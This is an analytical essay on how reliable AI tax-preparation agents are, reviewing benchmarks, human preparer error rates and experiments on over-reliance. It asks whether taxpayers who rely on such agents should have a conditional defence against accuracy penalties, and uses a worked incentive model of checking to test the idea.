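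An example in *RuleTrek* (2026) shows how a check can miss a mistake of law. An agent running on the model Qwen3.8-Flash calculated a tax bill of $16,564, inspected more of the worksheets and validated its output. The answer was still wrong because the agent had never retrieved a rule about netting (offsetting some amounts against others), and further checks of its arithmetic would not have revealed the omission.

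Asking several AI systems the same question may at least reveal a disagreement. Shibu describes a consultant, Zhiyao Pei, who asked three chatbots how California's franchise tax applied to his business. One of them, Google's Gemini, called another's work a "hallucination". Pei could tell that at least one chatbot was wrong but not which, so he paid the highest amount any of them suggested. That protected him from a penalty at the risk of paying too much tax.

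### Chatbots that answer questions

The Washington Post's 16-question review in 2024 is the best-known test of tax chatbots, but it is now mainly of historical interest. Futurism's *Taxation Without Representation* reports that TurboTax's assistant got more than half of the questions wrong and H&R Block's got 30% wrong. A journalist chose the questions, and both companies appeared to start fixing the answers after he asked them for comment.

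A more recent figure is much less informative than it sounds. Shibu and others reported in 2026 that researchers at Loyola University Chicago had asked chatbots how much of a home sale is exempt from tax, and that the answers were wrong two-thirds of the time. The figure appears to come from *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency*, in which Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz (2025) instead asked a single model, GPT-4o, to find a known drafting flaw in the law on home sales. For some couples who sell early because of a job move, the statute doesn't make clear whether the limit on tax-free profit is $500,000 or $375,000.

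The researchers tried each of three prompts once, and GPT-4o found the flaw only when the prompt quoted the ambiguous phrase. A second round, which added a version of the law written as computer code, had the same result. The "two-thirds" figure therefore refers to two prompts out of three, on a question that an IRS regulation has already settled for taxpayers. It is almost no evidence of how often a chatbot misleads someone selling a house.

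Woock's test was closer to what taxpayers do. Three testers each put seven questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, for a total of 63 transcripts. The chatbots got nearly everything right on three questions from an IRS practice quiz for tax professionals. They did worse on four open-ended questions from fictional taxpayers, sometimes telling them to file in the wrong state or giving a standard deduction that was off by nearly $3,000. Woock noted that wrong answers sounded as confident as right ones, so users couldn't use the tone to spot errors.

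Larger tests also show high but imperfect accuracy. The best model in Vals AI's *TaxEval v2*, a test of tax questions, scored 80.38% in September 2026. Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench*, from the same month, gave agents 193 research questions, mostly about corporate tax, and let them search the web and read legal documents. Experts listed an average of about 24 points that each answer had to cover. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led with 77.64% when partial credit was given, but it covered every required point on only 49.22% of the questions. Omissions are a particular problem for lay users, because an answer can be accurate in what it says and still leave out the form or exception that matters. Fable took about 29 minutes and cost about $13 per question, a rough guide to the price of a serious second opinion from an AI.

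### Agents that complete returns

Completing a tax return is harder than answering a question because one wrong figure can make many others wrong. The Star's *A word to the wise* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, describes a test of four chatbots on eight fictional taxpayers. The chatbots missed the correct refund or bill by more than $2,000 on average. They did better when the testers first sorted the information by tax form, which most taxpayers would not know how to do.

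Bock, Molisee and colleagues (2025) introduced the most established test, *TaxCalcBench*, while working at Column Tax, which sells a conventional tax engine and so had an interest in the result. The test gives the model all the facts for 51 fairly simple invented returns in an organised form, so the model doesn't have to read documents or interview anyone. A return passes only if every important line is exactly right. In July 2025, 32% of the returns from the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, passed.

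That figure rose to 52% when Bock and colleagues allowed an error of $5 on each line. Many models had calculated tax from the percentage brackets, while the IRS requires people with taxable income under $100,000 to use a printed table. As a result, one model calculated $2,789 instead of $2,792. Almost no layperson would notice a $3 error, but it also wouldn't lead to a penalty for a substantial understatement. Returns that fail a benchmark are therefore often much less dangerous than the failure rate suggests.

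Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, ran the same set of cases on newer models. OpenAI's GPT-6 got 38% of returns exactly right without help and 66% with web search. The researchers then had GPT-6 turn the IRS forms and instructions into a computer program, with separate code for each line. They ran the program on sample returns with known answers, and GPT-6 rewrote the code for any line that came out wrong. The finished program got 100% of a separate set of returns right.

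So the same model can be wrong on most returns or on none, depending on how the developer uses it. A taxpayer cannot see the difference, because both methods produce the same official form with plausible figures. Accounting Today's *AI can't do accounting benchmarks are asking the wrong question* similarly complains that these tests examine a model without the tax engine that a real product would pair with it. The complaint is fair for a product like TaxGPT, which enters figures into an accountant's existing program. It is less convincing when someone gives a folder of documents to a general-purpose assistant.

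A perfect tax engine also cannot correct bad inputs. Columbia DAPLab's *TaxLab* tests whether an agent can gather the right ones. The agent receives IRS guidance, an empty return and part of the taxpayer's information, and has to question a simulated taxpayer to get the rest. Across 55 cases for the 2025 tax year, Claude Opus 5.5 had the best result of nine models on the fields that a CPA had marked as important, filling in all of them in 64.0% of returns. Fable 5.1 did best on the final outcome, which it got right in 81.8% of cases. A return can therefore show the correct refund and still contain a mistake further up the form.

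Opus 5.5's error rate on the deduction for medical and dental costs was 5.2 times its average. If developers published error rates like this, a user with large medical bills would know which part of her return to take to an accountant.

micro1's *Realm*, a test by an AI data company, shows where mistakes arise when agents work from the original documents. In April 2026 three models passed about half of the checks on figures they only had to copy, about 40% of those on intermediate calculations, and about 23% of those on final amounts such as the tax due. Newer models have overtaken these, but the pattern matters for liability. The figures that a taxpayer can most easily compare with her papers were the ones the models got right most often.

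Companies' own figures can leave out errors that users haven't noticed. For example, few of the accounting firms that use Magnetic claimed on its accuracy guarantee, but they can claim only for mistakes they have noticed.

### How often people get it wrong

Human tax preparers also make many mistakes. In 2014 undercover investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO) took invented tax situations to 19 branches of commercial tax preparation chains. Only two calculated the right refund, and the errors ranged from $52 too little to $3,718 too much. GAO also used IRS audit data for 2006 to 2009 to estimate that 60% of returns from paid preparers contained errors, compared with 50% of returns that people prepared themselves.

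This doesn't prove that preparers are worse than amateurs, since people with complicated finances are more likely to hire one. The audits also counted errors caused by taxpayers hiding income, which no preparer could have corrected. 19 branches are also too few to represent a profession that includes both CPAs and seasonal staff with no credentials.

Comparing AI with human preparers is even harder, because none of the AI tests above gave the same returns to people. TaxLab's simulated taxpayer also answers more honestly than some real clients do. Still, an agent that gets 64% of returns completely right is not obviously worse than the help many taxpayers already pay for. If a court refuses to excuse a user because AI makes mistakes, it should explain why it excuses clients of accountants, who also make mistakes. One reason is that accountants are trained and licensed, but many tax preparers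 are neither.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. She compares the person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because blaming the nearest human protects the technology and its maker.

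One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot switched off, so the pilots suddenly had to do by hand what the automation normally did. They stalled the plane, and much of the blame fell on them.

A taxpayer who signs a return prepared by an AI agent is responsible for every line, but she has little chance of finding a mistake of law by reading it. Yadamsuren writes in *Transitioning Tax Law into Computational Systems* that tax software in general increasingly automates decisions, "but accountability remains human", and that most users cannot inspect the reasoning. If the law requires such users to review their returns carefully, the only effect may be to decide in advance that they will pay for the mistakes they miss.

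One reply is that she did not have to use the agent. An airline pilot has little choice about flying with an autopilot, but a taxpayer who knows she can't check a return can take it to an accountant. Choudhary (2026), a professor of information systems, recommends using consumer AI "to prepare the conversation, not to prepare the return". Woock advises people to think carefully before relying on AI if nothing else would catch its mistakes in time.

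That is a good reason to hold her responsible if she ignored a clear warning and could afford a better option, but not if her accountant used the agent without telling her. The reply also changes her fault from failing to notice an error to choosing an unreliable helper. To judge that choice, a court would need to know how reliable the agent was for returns like hers and how much of this she could have found out. GPT-6's scores of 38% and 100% suggest that she could have learned very little from the model's name.

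The same reply could apply to people who hire accountants. They too could have done the work themselves, yet courts let them rely on advice they cannot check. If agents become as reliable as accountants, it will be hard to argue that using one is careless in itself.

### When the agent is better than the reviewer

Human review can make a very accurate agent's work worse. Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the wrong returns but adds an error to 3% of the right ones. If an agent gets 360 of 1,000 returns wrong, as the best one in TaxLab roughly did, the reviewer fixes 180 and adds errors to about 19, leaving 199 wrong. If the agent gets only 20 wrong, the reviewer fixes 10 and adds errors to about 29, leaving 39 wrong, nearly twice as many. At these invented review rates, review stops helping once the agent's error rate falls below about 6%.

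Experts' answers can be wrong too. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) re-examined a widely used set of 300 tax problems and corrected 27 of the official answers, because the program that produced them let one line fall below zero. The corrections could change a model's score by up to nine percentage points. Han and colleagues compared 50 pieces of tax code written by Opus 5.5 with a reference program and found seven real differences. Opus was wrong in six. In the seventh, the reference program used $400,000 for some widowed taxpayers instead of the $200,000 in the IRS instructions. As agents improve, a larger share of disagreements will come from the reviewer's mistakes, so a reviewer who disagrees with an agent should look up the rule before changing the return.

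Reviewers may also get worse at finding the mistakes that remain. According to the framework in The Tax Adviser, accountants may look less closely at each return as AI increases the number they handle, and staff may learn to operate the tools without learning the tax law behind them. An accounting firm handles enough returns to learn from rare mistakes, but a taxpayer could use a very accurate agent all her life without seeing a mistake, even if she checks every return.

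A taxpayer knows things that an AI agent does not, such as whether she had a second job, received money from her parents or used the spare room as an office. Even a more accurate model cannot work these out from a folder of documents that doesn't mention them. As agents improve, it makes more sense to ask her to confirm the facts on her return than to second-guess the law. She could fairly be blamed for not noticing that a bank statement was missing from the folder. But if the agent had every fact and misread the rule on home offices, even a careful taxpayer would have had little chance of catching the error, and the better the agent's record, the less reason she would have had to doubt it.

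## Whether a reliance defence would make people check less

In *Boyle*, the Supreme Court predicted, with little evidence, that a looser standard would make people lax about deadlines. Similarly, if the taxpayer in the running example could escape her $3,000 penalty by blaming the AI agent, she would have less reason to compare the return with her documents.

Whether people would check less depends on the terms of the defence. A blanket defence would cancel the penalty for anyone who relied on an agent, while a conditional one would cancel it only for those who had first made a specified, reasonable check.

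### A $60 check

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the law professor Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. The economist Steven Shavell later built formal models in which people take a precaution if it costs them less than the liability it avoids.

Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake on 5% of returns. Checking a return takes $60 worth of the user's time and catches 60% of those mistakes, which she then corrects. Each remaining mistake brings a $3,000 penalty. If she doesn't check, her average penalty per return is 0.05 × $3,000, or $150.

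With no reliance defence, checking saves her an expected 0.05 × 0.6 × $3,000, or $90, which is more than the $60 the check costs, so she checks. With a blanket excuse, she never pays a penalty, so checking saves nothing and she skips it. With a conditional excuse, she faces the full expected penalty of $150 if she skips the check and no penalty if she makes it, because the excuse covers the mistakes she misses.

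| Rule | Expected penalty without a check | Expected penalty with a check | Saving from checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | $150 | $60 | $90 |
| Blanket excuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Conditional excuse | $150 | $0 | $150 |

A conditional defence can therefore encourage more checking than no defence. Without one, even a careful user pays for the mistakes she misses, so checking protects her only partly. The defence raises the savings from checking from $90 to $150, which would change the behaviour of people whose check costs between those amounts, perhaps because they have more documents. Someone whose check costs $60 would check under either rule.

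Negligence law has the same effect on drivers, who owe nothing for an accident if they drove carefully enough. It also shares the weakness that it may demand too much care. If the penalty is a fair measure of the harm, a $120 check that prevents $90 of penalties isn't worth making. But people would make it to qualify for a defence worth $150, so the required check should be cheap.

### When checking does not pay

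The incentive to check shrinks as agents improve. If the agent makes a serious mistake on only 1% of returns, checking saves an average of $18 with no defence and $30 with a conditional excuse. Both are less than the $60 that checking costs, so a user who cares only about money signs without checking. She stops checking once the error rate falls below about 3.3% with no defence, or below 2% with a conditional excuse, so the choice between the two rules affects whether she checks only between those rates.

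Making the check cheaper would make more difference than changing the rule. If she could catch the same share of mistakes in 15 minutes, at a cost of $15, checking would be worthwhile even at a 1% error rate, with or without the conditional excuse.

These sums also hold only if the IRS finds every mistake. If it finds one in ten, the savings at a 5% error rate fall from $90 to $9 and from $150 to $15. Restoring the savings would take a $30,000 penalty on a $15,000 understatement, which few people would think fair for an honest mistake.

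The IRS's computers compare people's returns with the forms that employers and banks send in, so leaving out income reported on one of those forms is much easier to detect than deducting a personal expense as a business one. This is also the mistake the user is best placed to find, so the threat of a penalty is strongest where her checking is most useful.

A low chance of detection creates a more awkward problem, because many mistakes save the taxpayer money. If she finds and corrects the $15,000 understatement, she pays tax that the IRS had only a one-in-ten chance of collecting. Checking would find such a mistake on 3% of returns and raise her expected tax by $405 per return, far more than it saves in penalties. A purely selfish taxpayer would prefer not to check, whatever the rule on excuses, so the model works only for people who want to file an honest return.

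Other mistakes cost the taxpayer money, so she has a reason to look for them even without the threat of a penalty. But they can be hard to find. As RealClearMarkets points out, an AI system may never mention a credit the user did not know to ask about.

### Checks made for show

A conditional excuse rewards users for the checking they can prove, which may differ from the checking they did. If a user could qualify by ticking a box marked "I have reviewed this return", she would get the full $150 benefit for a second's work. In *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop*, Spatola fears that human oversight of AI in government could similarly become a "procedural checkpoint" with no real judgement behind it.

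Suppose a convincing but false record of a check costs $5 to produce. Someone who fakes the record pays that $5 and risks the $150 expected penalty if officials detect the fake. Honest checking is cheaper only if officials detect more than about 37% of fakes.

Tax software could make it harder to fake a check by planting a small mistake in the draft, asking the user to find it, and removing it before filing. Airport security services test screeners in a similar way, with images of weapons that are not in the bag. A log of which pages the user opened would be weaker evidence of checking, since she can open a page without reading it.

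Judges would also find it hard to recognise an honest check. They see only the returns on which a check failed or never happened, because someone whose check worked has no penalty to dispute. And once the IRS has pointed to the wrong line on a return, it is hard to believe that a careful person missed it, even though an honest check misses 40% of mistakes under the assumptions above.

Judges who were too strict would weaken the incentive to check only to a limited extent. Even if they rejected the defence of every honest user whose check had missed something, checking would still save a user $90, the same as with no defence. Judges who were too lenient could weaken the incentive more. If they excused 40% of the people who had never checked, the saving would also fall to $90. If they excused more than 60%, the saving would be less than the $60 that checking costs.

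### What a developer gains from fewer mistakes

The rule for users also affects how much a more accurate agent is worth to them. Suppose a developer could cut its agent's error rate from 5% to 2.5%. With no defence, a user of the original agent spends $60 on checking and still expects to pay $60 in penalties, for a total of $120. With the improved agent, she is better off not checking, and her expected penalty is $75. She should be willing to pay up to $45 more per return for the improved agent.

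The improvement is worth nothing to her under a blanket excuse. It is also worth nothing under a conditional excuse, because she would spend $60 on the check and pay no penalty whichever agent she used, so she would gain only if the developer got the error rate below 2%. This is a real disadvantage of the conditional excuse, although users seldom know an agent's error rate and so could not reward much of the improvement anyway.

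Congress could correct this by charging the developer for the mistakes the defence excuses. At a 5% error rate, 2% of returns would contain a mistake that an honest check had missed. A $3,000 charge for each would cost the developer an average of $60 per return, and halving the error rate would save it $30 per return. The existing penalty on tax return preparers covers only some of these mistakes, because it applies only to unreasonable positions.

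### Would people trust an AI less than an accountant?

If people's trust followed the courts' treatment of accountants and software, they would rely much less on AI advice than on an accountant's. Swider's *CPAs vs. AI Tax Advisors* compared the two kinds of advice in an experiment with 302 Americans, most of whom had last filed their taxes themselves with software.

The participants read about Alex, a self-employed web developer who bought lunch in a café during video calls with clients and wondered whether the meals were deductible. Some read advice from a CPA and others read the same advice from an AI chatbot. Half of the advisers told Alex to deduct the meals and half advised against it. A control group of 63 saw no recommendation.

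On a scale from 0 to 10, participants rated how likely Alex was to rely on the advice at 7.52 for the CPA and 6.94 for the chatbot. The difference was statistically significant but small, and Swider attributes it to the belief that CPAs know more about tax and are keener to reduce it. The adviser's recommendation mattered far more, with ratings of 8.30 for advice to claim the deduction and 6.13 for advice against it.

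The advice also changed what participants expected Alex to do. On a scale from -10 (certain not to claim) to 10 (certain to claim), the control group averaged 3.97. The average fell to -1.80 when the chatbot advised against the deduction, almost as low as the -2.03 when the CPA advised against it.

Participants predicted a fictional person's behaviour for a flat fee of $2, and Swider did not measure whether anyone would have checked the advice. The experiment therefore cannot show whether an excuse would make people check less. But it suggests that, without the promise of an excuse, people trust AI almost as much as they trust accountants, and that they are most willing to accept advice that saves them money. A good rule would require the most care with that kind of advice.

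### What people do when mistakes cost them money

People often say they check AI's work when it matters. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the US and found that many reported checking, for example by comparing an answer with other websites. A quarter of the participants in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) said that how much they checked depended on the possible consequences of a mistake.

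People also seem to check more when they expect to have to defend the work. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), based on interviews about small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, quotes a sales and marketing lead who looked for sources even when an answer seemed right, to "defend what it has outputted". A taxpayer who expected to have to prove to the IRS that she had checked might do the same. But people tend to overstate how careful they are, so experiments are a better guide than interviews to how much they check.

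Wharton Executive Education (2026) describes three experiments by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave on "cognitive surrender", their term for accepting an AI's answer uncritically. In the experiment most relevant to penalties, they gave 450 people a set of reasoning puzzles and a chatbot set up to get some right and others wrong. About half of the people earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether they were right.

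Participants who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong rejected its answer 20.0% of the time without the payments and feedback, and 42.3% of the time with them. The incentives also made them slightly more likely to follow correct advice, so they had not just become more suspicious. But they still accepted most of the wrong answers. Even with the incentives, participants got 45.5% of the puzzles right when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% on a puzzle they had to solve without it.

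Shaw and Nave did not test the payments separately from the feedback, so the money may explain only part of the improvement. Taxpayers get no such feedback, and a return that the IRS never questions may still be wrong.

In another of their experiments, participants with a chatbot available got 51.9% of answers right when they had unlimited time and 38.9% when they had 30 seconds per puzzle. A rule that required a check would do little for someone short of time, such as a taxpayer who started her return on the evening of April 15.

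*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of a penalty. The researchers asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, because the AI model they used almost always got these wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. Some earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining.

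In one of these experiments, with 843 participants, the researchers reminded people of the payments and penalties before every question. Among those who could consult the AI, the money at stake reduced average requests for advice from 5.27 to 4.53 out of six. The share of right answers rose from 11% to 16%, and the share of questions people declined to answer rose from 2% to 8%. The stakes helped but did not undo the harm from the bad advice, since people with no AI and no money at stake got 28% right.

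Having the AI also made people much more confident. In an earlier experiment by the same team, average confidence was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it, and still 73.5 when money was at stake. Overconfidence weakens every rule in the worked example, because a user who believes her agent makes mistakes on 1% of returns will behave as if checking saves $18 or $30, even if the true rate is 5%.

On the film questions, the AI was wrong by design and participants, unlike people filing a tax return, could not look anything up. The experiments therefore measured whether participants trusted the AI, not whether they checked its work. A $3,000 penalty should make people more careful than the loss of 10 cents, but the penalty is unlikely and would come much later, whereas participants risked their 10 cents on every question.

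*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) offers an explanation for the limited effect of penalties. In its model, people accept an AI's advice when working out their own answer takes more effort than it is worth. Higher stakes reduce over-reliance but never remove it while thinking takes effort. The paper proposes a bonus for making an independent decision, which significantly reduced over-reliance in an experiment with 180 people. A conditional excuse works similarly, since it rewards the user for her effort even if she misses the mistake. But unlike the bonus, which is certain and immediate, the excuse helps only if the IRS later finds something wrong.

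A newer trial, *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, should give clearer evidence about penalties. Researchers, some of them at Clemson University, had people count objects in pictures with and without an AI's suggestion, and assigned them one of three penalties for miscounting. They planned to finish in October 2026.

### 2,334 cases of invented material

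Lawyers already have no reliance defence for their citations, which are quick to check. If the threat of punishment were enough to make people check, invented citations should be rare.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher, keeps a database of court decisions about material that AI made up. It contained 712 decisions in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by November 23, 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

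Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of these cases involve people representing themselves. But the number involving lawyers has also grown. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), which uses Charlotin's data, counts 14 US decisions involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October 10.

The totals do not show that lawyers have become more careless, because nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write. Lawyers' use of AI has grown quickly. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If use grew faster than the number of cases, lawyers could be checking more carefully than before.

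The database also omits false citations that a lawyer caught before filing and those that nobody noticed. Charlotin includes a case only if the court discussed the AI material in more than a passing reference, and usually only if the court found or implied that the material was invented. The figures can't show whether lawyers or people without a lawyer are more careless. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, attributes 64% of the British entries to people without a lawyer and 18% to lawyers, but warns against reading these as error rates.

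The number of cases now seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. Some of the latest drop may be temporary, since recent decisions take time to find. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools. If he is right, developers have done more to reduce invented citations than the threat of punishment has.

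Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* gives some reason to doubt that better models explain the fall in 2026. It covers more than 8,000 citations from eight generations of free ChatGPT models and finds that GPT-5.1 invented 6.57% of its citations, a significantly higher rate than before. But GPT-5.1 came out in 2025, so newer models may still explain the fall. Lawyers may also have learned from other lawyers' embarrassment.

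Punishment is also milder than one might expect when there is no defence. Of the 50 most recent decisions in Charlotin's database at the end of May 2026, only five list a financial penalty, ranging from C$100 to US$22,749. Twenty of the 50 involved lawyers, two of whom had to pay. Several other lawyers faced a reprimand, a referral to their regulator or an order to explain themselves, so the final number of penalties may be higher.

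Some courts impose no penalty, as in *Clinco*. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a federal appeals case in which a dissenting judge wanted sanctions for "an astonishing number" of wrong and invented citations, but the majority only reminded the lawyer to be careful. A mild sanction weakens a lawyer's incentive to check, much as a low chance of detection does.

Even so, checking takes only a minute, so a lawyer who weighed the risk would almost always do it. Those who don't check probably haven't weighed the risk. They may trust the tool or assume that a colleague has checked. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, notes that the problem has persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses. Harsher penalties might do less for these lawyers than a required step just before filing.

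Some courts are trying to make checking mandatory. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions an amendment to court rules under which filers must verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". The Free Law Project, a nonprofit, has made this easier with several free tools that compare AI's work with real court records. Tax has no equivalent tool for checking whether an agent has read a rule on deductions correctly.

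### Taxpayers, penalties and the Australian rule

Research on tax penalties is mostly about honesty rather than care. In the standard economic model, a taxpayer weighs the tax she would save by hiding income against the chance and size of a penalty. Swider notes that many experiments follow this pattern, giving people income that the tax authority doesn't know about and asking how much they will report. Such experiments can show whether a penalty deters cheating, but they provide little evidence about whether it makes an honest person check a return more closely.

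Swider's own data are weak evidence that penalties matter less than lawmakers hope. Participants who thought the penalties for improper deductions were severe did not expect Alex to rely significantly less on the advice. Participants' beliefs about the chance of an audit made no significant difference either. Swider measured opinions that people already held and did not vary the penalty, so a real change in the law could have a larger effect.

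People have other reasons to be careful. Swider cites a 2023 survey in which taxpayers ranked an accurate return as their top priority, whether they used software or a professional. If most people check because they want to be right, a blanket excuse would reduce checking less than it does in the worked example, and a conditional excuse would also make less difference.

There is little direct evidence about taxpayers who use AI. *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI* describes a field experiment on 645 households in Dallas County, Texas. All of them could use a website that helped people appeal against their property tax, and a random half also got an AI chatbot. This design can show whether a chatbot changes what people do, but not how they would respond to an excuse from accuracy-related penalties, because a failed appeal does not bring such a penalty.

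Australia's safe harbour for clients of registered tax agents has protected people from penalties since 2010, so it should be the best real-world test. No published study appears to have measured whether those clients became less careful. Measuring this now would be difficult because the safe harbour arrived together with a new national system for registering tax agents, and any change in the quality of returns could have come from better agents. Comparing clients with people who prepare their own returns is also difficult, since the two groups may differ in other ways.

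Even good data on the Australian rule would be an imperfect guide to AI. Clients can qualify without reviewing the finished return, so the data could show whether an excuse makes people better at handing over documents, but not whether it would make them check an AI agent's work.

### What the user would have to do

A workable conditional excuse would require checks that an ordinary person can make. Before filing, the user would check each income document against the return and confirm a short list of facts that her papers might not show, such as gifts from abroad. She would compare the main figures with the previous year's and ask the agent to explain any large change. If the agent flagged an item as uncertain, she would look it up in official guidance or take it to a professional.

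She would not have to confirm the agent's reading of the law. If she had made the required checks and the agent misread the rule on home offices, the excuse would apply unless an explanation or a warning should have made her suspicious. Advice that sharply reduced her tax should count as a reason for suspicion, because Swider's participants accepted such advice so readily.

Mistakes that the check is meant to catch are harder to deal with. If any such mistake disqualified her from the defence, she would again pay for everything she missed, and the defence would give her no extra incentive to check. It could instead cover an isolated slip but not an obvious gap. Someone who overlooked one misread digit among 40 figures would qualify. The client who signed a return showing half of the previous year's investment income would not, because comparing it with the old return would have revealed the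 missing page.

The IRS could publish the checklist each year, and developers could build it into their products. A question about gifts from abroad would have helped Jiaxing Huang more than any penalty did. The software would save dated copies of the user's documents, their answers and the draft they reviewed, so that they could prove years later that they had checked it.

American law already contains a loose version of this rule, because a taxpayer's effort counts in her favour. Under this rule, though, she would know beforehand how much effort was enough. In the worked example, a user who thinks an honest check would give her only an even chance of convincing an official expects checking to save her $120, not $150.

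One objection is that a checklist would be hardest on people who struggle with paperwork, including those who are ill or read little English. They might also gain among the most from a cheap agent. Congress could guarantee an excuse to anyone who completes the checklist and still let these people claim the general reasonable-cause defence if they don't complete it. That would slightly weaken everyone else's incentive to complete the checklist.

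A checklist could also become outdated. If agents became so good at copying figures that only one return in a thousand had the wrong total, tracing every document would waste millions of hours. People might do it anyway to keep the excuse, or ignore the whole list because part of it was pointless. To keep the list current, the IRS would need to know where agents were still making mistakes, and developers would have to share their agents' error rates.

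The IRS might reply that it has no time to read records of people's checks. A similar argument persuaded the Supreme Court in *Boyle*. The argument is weaker for mistakes on a return than for missed deadlines, because the IRS already considers reasonable cause case by case when a taxpayer disputes an accuracy-related penalty. A standard record would probably be quicker to assess than a taxpayer's memory of what she did three years earlier.

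The hardest objection is that a user could pick an agent known for generous deductions, complete every check on the list and keep the tax saved by any legal mistake the IRS missed. If the IRS found the mistake, she would pay the tax and interest but no penalty. Congress could prevent this by limiting the excuse to agents that had passed an independent test of legal accuracy, much as Australia limits its safe harbour to registered professionals. Someone would then have to run the tests, and if an approved agent misread a rule for thousands of people, the government would have to explain why it had approved the agent.
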